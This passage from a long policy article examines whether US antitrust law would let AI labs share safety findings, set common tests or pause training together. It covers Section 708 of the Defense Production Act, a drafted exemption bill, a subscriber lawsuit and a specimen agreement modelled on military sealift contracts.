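2. If a model fails, its developer stops further work on it.
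3. Other developers are told, and they stop developing similar models.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step causes most of the legal trouble. In the example, the lab that found the problem has its own reason to stop. The other two stop because the scheme calls for it, even though their models may never have failed a test.

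Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of a coordinated pause, and Felstead finds that the antitrust risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk, but no lab can be confident that the others will stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all labs to pause training for six months, and none did.

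A formal agreement would give the labs that confidence, but a court might treat it as a plain restriction on output. As a middle option, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

Felstead mainly argues that the features that make a pause effective also make it easier to attack in court. Labs need firm commitments, a duty to report failed tests, a way to verify that everyone has stopped, and consequences for anyone who cheats. These all help prove that competitors made an agreement and what its terms were. Plaintiffs could read the contract and the inspection reports, whereas in an ordinary cartel case they may have to infer the agreement from phone calls and matching prices.

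Proving an agreement is only part of an antitrust case. Companies run joint ventures under detailed written contracts, and courts judge most of these ventures under the rule of reason. The harder questions are whether a court would do the same for a pause and, if so, whether safety would count in the pause's favour.

On the first question, the Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that courts ordinarily condemn output limits among competitors without further inquiry. On the second, Felstead points to *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

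Labs could answer that the engineers' ban applied to safe and dangerous projects alike, while a pause would follow a failed test and end when the developers had a fix. According to *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, some Supreme Court opinions have also allowed more lenient review of self-regulation by "learned professions", including engineers. But a restraint still needs some benefit to competition. Common tests could plausibly provide one, since customers may buy more from an industry they trust. A benefit is much harder to show for a halt in training, which mainly protects people who are not customers.

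Felstead thinks a court might be more generous because the risks are catastrophic, but a company's lawyers have to consider that it might not be. Suppose a three-month pause deprived 20 million subscribers of improvements worth $2 a month to each. Their loss would be $120 million, and treble damages would be $360 million. State attorneys general could also sue, whatever the federal agencies thought of the pause.

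OpenAI has already published a promise that could raise this problem. Its charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could decide by itself to stop competing, but Felstead notes that assisting a rival presumably needs the rival's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement. The clause is so vague that it may never take effect.

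### The 2026 debate

#### The request for guidance

The Justice Department and the FTC invited comments in 2026 on new guidance to replace the collaboration guidelines they had withdrawn in 2024. Several commenters raised AI safety:

- The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wrote specifically to ask for guidance on AI safety and security.
- The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, listed safety testing and standards among the kinds of cooperation that often help competition.
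- ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, wanted the rule of reason to apply to safety standards that remain open to all companies on equal terms.
- a16z (2026), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, asked for safe harbours for testing and for sharing information about misuse. It wanted exchanges of future output and innovation plans to "remain highly suspect".

The a16z position would protect shared findings and common tests but leave joint delays and pauses exposed to antitrust liability, because labs cannot agree on a delay without discussing their plans. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks when Just Security published its article in August, and antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in November.

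#### Anthropic's offer

By late June the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". It wanted labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. It warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up.

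The offer is conditional, and no public record has turned up of other labs accepting its terms. An American antitrust exemption would only partly satisfy those terms, because it would not bind labs abroad or protect anyone from liability under foreign competition law.

#### Latta's amendment

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted an antitrust exemption dated 18 June in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026). It would protect all four kinds of cooperation, provided the companies acted to reduce a listed risk, such as help with biological or cyber weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, or AI that people can no longer monitor or shut down.

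Companies that wanted to coordinate a delay would first have to notify the Attorney General and the FTC in writing, describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They would not need approval, and the text sets no waiting period. Under Section 708, by contrast, the Attorney General must approve an agreement and officials must supervise it. Latta's version would give companies an affirmative defence, so they would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety.

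The draft might protect the companies less than they hoped. For delays, it covers exchanges of "information or assistance" to coordinate a restriction, but it does not expressly cover the restriction itself. A court would probably read it as covering both, since the notice has to describe the restriction, but a plaintiff could argue otherwise. The defence would also be unavailable if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The companies could therefore lose their protection after giving notice and pausing.

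On 23 July Latta and three other members of Congress, two of them Democrats, introduced a similar bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Just Security reports that under the bill a court could stop a joint action that was likely to increase the risks, even if the companies had acted in good faith. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, though the title suggests that it did not survive. There is no sign that the Collaboration Act has passed either chamber.

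#### The companies' request, and a lawsuit

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He asked the government to mediate talks between labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

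Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the public exchange was an illegal agreement to slow down, and that it reduces the value of their subscriptions. The claim looks hard to prove, because the statements Huamani reports set no dates or limits on anyone's work. I have found no ruling in the case. Still, the suit shows that the companies have reason to fear litigation, since they were sued over a public discussion of a slowdown.

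In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration has also dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had described in public.

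#### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord calls for four layers of checks at each company:

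- controls that monitor what models can do during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent directors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Mascellino reports that the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law, but committed to them anyway.

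The accord encourages common standards but offers no antitrust help for a joint delay or pause. Nothing in Mascellino's account of the two-page document suggests that it protects the companies from lawsuits. The federal agencies might hesitate to challenge meetings that the President had endorsed, but private plaintiffs would have no reason to hesitate.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes four existing paths, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Felstead and Just Security discuss several similar routes, and a voluntary agreement under Section 708 would be another candidate.

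| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency's view of a specific plan in advance | Often takes months and does not stop private lawsuits |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research, and actual rather than treble damages | Excludes agreements that restrict output |
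| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for sharing information about cyber threats | Does not cover most AI risks |
| New federal guidelines | A general statement of what the agencies will accept | Not yet issued, and would not bind private plaintiffs or states |

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed a special exemption. Most who answered opposed one. Many thought the rule of reason could handle such cases, with help from guidance or prompt review letters. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought Congress might write rules that technology would soon make obsolete.

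Their case is convincing for shared findings and common tests, which companies already manage to some extent without an exemption. In cybersecurity, however, the agencies issued guidance in April 2014 saying that antitrust law should not block the sharing of threat information, and Congress still passed an exemption 20 months later.

The experts' confidence in the rule of reason seems misplaced for joint delays and pauses, because a court might never apply it. One of the Chamber's respondents argued that the *Professional Engineers* decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. That respondent still preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can change guidance more easily, but guidance cannot protect a pause from a private lawsuit. The cleanest solution, according to Felstead, is a law that requires labs to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold,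 because obeying a legal requirement is not a conspiracy. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

### Would an exemption entrench the largest companies?

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. This suspicion deserves to be taken seriously. Companies develop expensive new models partly because their rivals do. If the leading labs all paused, they could keep selling subscriptions to their existing models while postponing the cost of replacing them. They would all benefit even if the danger they cited turned out to be small.

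Common tests can also favour large companies. A lab with thousands of staff can handle months of safety testing that would overwhelm a start-up, and the biggest companies would probably have the most say in setting the pass mark. Latta's amendment would let companies of any size cooperate, but it would not require a group to admit smaller rivals. It would also keep notices of joint delays secret, so a start-up might not learn that its largest competitors had agreed to a delay.

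The "moat" argument is weaker for a pause that binds only the leading companies, because rivals outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. That is why Anthropic wants every developer near the frontier to take part. The leaders would gain most from an exemption for themselves and regulations that slowed everyone else, which is the combination Ferguson questioned. But asking for both does not prove bad faith, because a company that sincerely feared its own products would also want rules that bound its rivals and permission to cooperate until those rules arrived.

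The safeguards in Latta's draft depend mostly on the companies' motives. A court would ask whether they had acted in good faith and for safety, but labs could meet that standard and still end up with less competition. Officials could seek an injunction against an unreasonable restriction, but only after the companies had told them about it. The draft also has no expiry date that would force a review of the exemption.

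## Could a standing agreement like the sealift ones work for AI safety?

A standing agreement under Section 708 could probably protect AI companies that share safety findings, write common tests and plan together for an emergency. On paper it could also cover a coordinated pause. But a pause would be much harder for the Attorney General to approve, and for officials to enforce, than a call for ships.

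### Who has proposed it?

Few people have proposed using Section 708 for AI companies, and no detailed design has turned up. Felstead named it in the conclusion of his 2025 paper as a tool for future work. The reforms he developed in the paper were a new exemption, changes to the law on joint research, and guidance from the antitrust agencies.

Congress has already passed Section 708, so AI companies would need only the executive branch's agreement to use it. Its defence works against private plaintiffs and state antitrust claims, which federal guidance cannot stop. Companies could also have the agreement in place before they needed it.

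Other work considers the DPA as a whole. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) describes it as among the most promising existing laws for overseeing advanced AI, but says a robust system would almost certainly require new legislation. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a similar case. Both works mainly concern the government's own powers over AI, not agreements among companies.

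A writer in Lawfare thinks the President would struggle to use the DPA to force companies to submit models for vetting, unless the models had a direct link to a particular defence effort. A commentator for the Institute for Law & AI wrote that powers designed for steel mills and tank factories fit awkwardly with a dispute about AI safeguards. These objections are mostly about compulsion, but agreements under Section 708 are voluntary, and the Lawfare writer lists voluntary arrangements among the Act's separate powers. An AI agreement would still have to serve the "national defense", and whether AI safety does so is unsettled.

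### A specimen agreement

The agreement below was drafted for this reference, and no agency, company or researcher is known to have proposed it. Each clause is adapted from one in the Maritime Administration's 2024 VISA text or its 2022 tanker agreement.

| Clause | Specimen AI agreement | Sealift counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The Secretary of Commerce, with Homeland Security as co-chair | MARAD, with USTRANSCOM as co-chair |
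| Finding | Advanced models that could help attackers make weapons, or that people cannot control, may pose a direct threat to the national defence | Conditions may pose a direct threat, and the military needs commercial ships |
| Members | US companies that train models above a set capability, plus cloud and chip companies as technical members | US companies that operate suitable ships |
| Planning committee | Officials chair; developers, independent evaluators and a customers' representative attend; no talk of prices or customers | Officials chair; operators and maritime unions attend; no contract talks |
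| Standby activities | Common tests, emergency contacts, exercises, twice-yearly reports on computing capacity | Plans for moving cargo, exercises, twice-yearly tonnage reports (VTA) |
| Trigger | Government evaluators confirm a failed test, and the Secretary of Commerce approves activation | USTRANSCOM's commander finds a shortage, and the Secretary of Defense approves activation |
| Stages | Warning; release hold of up to 60 days; training pause of up to 90 days | Stages I, II and III, each calling on more capacity (VISA) |
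| Records | Verbatim transcripts; members keep their papers for five years | The same in VISA; the VTA allows a summary |
| Exit | 30 days' written notice, after completing any active stage | The same in VISA |
| Term | Five years, unless the sponsor and the Attorney General renew it | The same |

Commerce is a plausible sponsor because the 2012 executive order that gave Section 708 powers to the Transportation Department gave them to Commerce too. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models with developers. The White House accord does not yet have a sponsor. President Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). That person could not sponsor a Section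 708 agreement unless the Senate had confirmed them.

Likely members include the eight companies that signed the accord or belong to the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Start-ups could join on the same terms, because a group open only to the largest companies would confirm the fear that they want to shut out rivals.

To join, a company would apply to the sponsor and then sign a contract obliging it to follow an activated stage, as under VISA. The contract matters because Section 708 protects companies that cooperate but has no penalty for one that breaks its promise.

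The specimen has three stages. In the warning stage, a company that has found a danger tells the others. A release hold stops members from releasing finished models with a similar ability until those models pass the test. A training pause stops them from developing such models further. As under VISA, officials could move to a stronger stage only if the weaker ones were not enough, and they could activate a stage for only some members. If one company's model failed a biology test, a company that made only image generators could keep working.

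The Attorney General would have to approve separate plans of action for the release hold and the training pause, much as carriers need approval for a Carrier Coordination Agreement. AI companies could likewise get a pause plan approved years before anyone activated it.

Fast-moving technology could make a five-year text obsolete, so the specimen copies VISA's yearly updates to its minimum commitments. Evaluators would publish a new list of tests every year. They could change the tests on their own, but changing what members had to do after a failure would need the Attorney General's approval.

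The specimen uses the tanker agreement's stricter wording for the antitrust defence, so members would have to show that officials had directed, overseen and approved each act. It also requires a lawyer from the Justice Department or the FTC to attend every planning meeting, which the tanker agreement allows but does not require.

### Case one: sharing a dangerous capability

Suppose three labs belong to the agreement. Lab A discovers that one of its unreleased models can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The lab also finds a way to make the model refuse.

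Lab A tells the government's evaluators the same day. It needs no antitrust protection to do this because it has made no agreement with a rival.

On Tuesday the evaluators confirm the danger. The Secretary of Commerce activates the warning stage and notifies the Attorney General and the FTC chair, who need not approve the stage again because it is already part of the agreement. Officials call a meeting for Wednesday, where lab A explains what its model did and how the lab fixed the problem. The antitrust defence should cover that discussion if officials chair it and keep to the agenda. They could close the meeting to the public if the details were classified.

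Under the rules for the sealift agreements, two engineers at different AI labs who discussed a fix by phone would probably have no antitrust defence unless an official was on the line. Officials could set up a technical working group and join every call, but the Just Security article calls for researchers to be able to contact each other directly and quickly. The Commerce Department could write its own, more flexible procedures, as the Energy Department did for nuclear fuel, but it could not waive the conditions in the statute.

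Lab B might also learn from the meeting that lab A was close to a release, and move up its own launch. Since lab B would be acting alone, antitrust law would probably not stop it. The specimen therefore borrows a safeguard from the tanker agreement, under which officials pass on sensitive information only when necessary and restrict how the recipients use it. Lab B could then learn about the virus and the fix without learning the release date.

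The agreement would add only a little legal protection, because companies can already share findings like these at low risk. For software flaws, an executive order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm vulnerabilities and coordinate patches, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The agreement would be more useful for biological dangers, particularly if officials had to share classified information with the labs.

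### Case two: a joint pause after a failed test

Now suppose that lab A has no fix. Labs B and C are training similar models, which have not failed any test.

| Step | Who must approve | Would the defence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The committee writes the virus test during standby | The Attorney General, by approving the agreement | Yes, if officials run the meetings |
| The committee drafts a plan for a training pause | The sponsor, with the Attorney General's permission to start | Yes, if officials run the meetings |
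| Lab A's model fails, and lab A stops training it | Nobody | Lab A needs no defence, because it acts alone |
| Labs B and C stop training similar models | The Attorney General, by approving the plan beforehand; then the Secretary of Commerce, by activating it | Yes, if the plan covers those models |
| All three also hold back an unrelated video generator | The plan does not allow it | No |
| The 90 days end without a fix, and the labs continue the pause together | The Attorney General, unless the plan already allows an extension | Only with approval |

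The plan would be most likely to fail at the Attorney General's test of necessity, because officials could ask each lab privately to stop, as the Pentagon has approached weapons makers one at a time. The labs would answer that separate requests would not solve their problem, because none of them wants to stop unless the others do too.

The Attorney General might then insist on a narrower design. Each lab could promise the government that it would pause if the evaluators told it to, and never discuss the pause with the other labs. This resembles the "mutual auditor" version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, with the government as the auditor. The labs would still need the antitrust defence, since a court could treat linked promises as one agreement. But they would exchange much less information, so the design would be more likely to pass the necessity test.

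Subscribers who sued over the pause could still win if they showed that the labs acted in order to violate antitrust law. An internal message from someone at a lab who was glad of the chance to postpone an expensive new model would help their case but might not be enough.

Business customers could sue as well. Suppose lab B had promised a hospital group a new model by June and missed the date because of a pause. The breach-of-contract defence in Section 708(o) might not help, because a failed test at a lab might not count as an emergency. Lab B would be wise to put a clause about pauses in its contracts.

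### How far does the comparison with sealift hold?

#### Supplying one buyer or withholding from a market

VISA makes ships available to a single government buyer, whereas a pause would withhold products from everyone. A critic could fairly ask how Section 708 could protect a halt in production, since its heading, which the Maritime Administration quotes in its tanker notice, refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply". The operative text is broader, however, and allows agreements that help provide for the national defence.

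VISA also takes services off the market when the military activates it. In the Gulf Coast example, the exporter in Houston would lose most of the sailings on the route, and its only benefit would be a better-supplied army. AI users would make a similar sacrifice during a pause. Section 708 already allows serious harm to customers when the country as a whole has enough to gain.

But the military pays freight on every ship it calls up, so it has a reason to release them. The Secretary of Commerce would pay nothing to prolong a pause, and the members might welcome more time to earn money from their existing models. The specimen therefore has fixed time limits and a seat for customers.

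In a version closer to sealift, the companies would supply something to the government. Members could promise evaluators 90 days with each new model before release, along with staff and computing power to test it. The public would still wait longer for new products, but the government would get a definite service. The Attorney General would probably approve this more readily than a training pause.

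#### Reasons to join

Shipping companies join for cargo and money, and few volunteer where those rewards are weak, as they are for domestic tankers. AI companies would have a different reason to join, the antitrust defence. It should be worth more to them than to container lines, because they have no equivalent to the lines' antitrust exemption under shipping law and subscribers have already sued four AI companies. The government could also copy VISA's main reward by giving members priority for federal AI contracts.

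This might persuade companies to join for the warnings and common tests, but a pause depends much more on who stays out. VISA is still useful if only three carriers out of four join, because the military gets those three carriers' ships. But if three AI labs out of four stop training, the fourth can take their customers and may build the dangerous model anyway. The company with the most to gain from staying out could be one that is behind and wants to catch up.

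The specimen agreement could reduce this problem by allowing a training pause only when every American developer near the frontier had joined. Members would then know that no domestic rival could keep training outside the agreement while they paused, but any one of these developers could block a pause by refusing to join. The planning group could still do useful work with four or five companies while it waited for the rest.

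#### Checking that members comply

AI training would be harder to monitor than shipping. VISA requires enrolled ships to report their positions, and a loading officer can see whether a ship has arrived. Training takes place inside a data centre, where a company could split a large run into smaller ones or describe it as other work. Felstead expects verification to be technically difficult and thinks companies would have huge incentives to cheat.

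Officials would have some ways to check. The largest training runs occupy many thousands of chips, and cloud companies can see how much computing power their customers use. The specimen therefore admits cloud and chip companies as technical members. Officials could also compare five years of members' records with the twice-yearly reports on computing capacity. But Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so no outside supplier could confirm its usage. Officials would also probably miss improvements that need relatively little computing power.

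A release hold would be much easier to check, because a company cannot sell a model to the public in secret. The specimen's first two stages are therefore not much harder to police than a call for ships. A training pause would depend on inspection methods that nobody has yet tried on this scale.

#### Companies and laws abroad

The Section 708 defence does not apply under foreign competition law, so European regulators could investigate a pause that the US government had approved. Felstead's 2025 paper explains that they might be unsympathetic because the European Union favours joint research partly for the benefit customers are expected to get from a "quicker launch" of new products, which a pause would delay.

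Foreign developers might also keep training during a pause. According to Just Security, the head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. A 90-day training pause could use up half to three-quarters of that remaining lead if foreign companies kept working at full speed.

A release hold could have the opposite effect, because Chinese companies have narrowed the gap partly by distillation, which requires access to the model being distilled. Just Security argues that American companies could delay foreign rivals by limiting early access to trusted partners, but only if the companies acted together, since a rival could learn from any comparable model that was widely available. This is the best national defence argument for an AI agreement, but it supports only holding back releases, not stopping training.

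An AI pause would be weaker if foreign developers stayed outside it. VISA doesn't have this problem with foreign ships, because the military can still hire them.

#### Time to write the agreement

The current tanker agreement took three years to go from draft to final text. The length of the software tasks that AI systems can finish on their own has been doubling about every four months, according to figures that Felstead cites from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. At that rate, it would double nine times in three years, a roughly 500-fold increase. An AI safety agreement that took three years to write might address dangers that had already arrived.

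The nuclear fuel consortium shows that the government can move faster. The labs would also benefit before the agreement was final, because the antitrust defence covers drafting. Once the Attorney General had let the sponsor approach them, the labs could discuss tests and triggers with officials present, though they could not yet carry out a joint delay.

The strongest reason to copy the sealift model is advance planning, which is what AI companies most lack. According to Felstead, Anthropic has acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous. If a test of a model produced an alarming result tomorrow, the companies would have to agree, in a hurry and without legal protection, on what the result meant, who should stop and when they could start again. A planning group could settle most of this while the agreement was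 on standby, and then rehearse it. VISA's 2021 exercise exposed gaps, which suggests that rehearsing an agreement matters as much as its text.

### Would a new law work better?

Latta's draft exemption is the clearest alternative, because it would cover the same kinds of cooperation without using the DPA.

| | Specimen under Section 708 | Latta's draft |
|---|---|---|
| New law needed | No | Yes |
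| Legal basis | A threat to the national defence | A list of AI dangers in the law itself |
| Who can start | The government | The companies |
| Approval of a joint delay | The Attorney General, in advance | None, but the companies must give notice |
| Officials at meetings | Always | Not required |
| Limits on using shared information | Officials set them | Companies must have reasonable internal controls |
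| Public record | Meeting notices, and records with exceptions | Notices of delays stay secret |
| Expiry | Five years | None |

Latta's draft would work better for sharing findings. The engineers at labs A and B could discuss the virus on Thursday without waiting for an official, as long as they did so in good faith and did not discuss prices or costs. The draft's list of dangers would also settle whether AI safety qualifies, which is unclear under Section 708.

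For a joint delay or pause, Section 708 has advantages for both customers and companies. Customers would have an independent decision before the harm began, and the agreement would expire unless renewed. The companies would have firmer protection than under Latta's draft, where they could lose the exemption after they had already paused. A change to a sealift agreement generally affects only what members do afterwards.

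Congress could also amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as Felstead has suggested, to allow safety pauses that companies had agreed through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". These conditions resemble those in Section 708, but the research Act offers weaker protection, and the companies would still have to persuade a court that a pause was reasonable.

States could offer another route. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long exempted private conduct from that law when a state clearly authorises and actively supervises it. A state would not have to make a finding about national defence or wait for the federal government. But it would need officials able to supervise the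 most advanced AI companies, and its permission might not protect the companies from lawsuits under other states' antitrust laws.

Politics may matter more than any of these legal differences. A Section 708 agreement would need support from a sponsor and an Attorney General in the administration that, according to Law360, dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao, who also distrust the request, have proposed their own structure for safety talks to use until Washington provides better leadership. These critics would find it easier to accept an agreement limited to warnings, common tests and early government access, which would also fit the administration's preference for voluntary measures. A training pause would probably have to wait for Congress. Congress could combine the two approaches by adopting Latta's protection for technical exchanges and requiring the Attorney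 General's approval and an expiry date for anything that keeps a product off the market.
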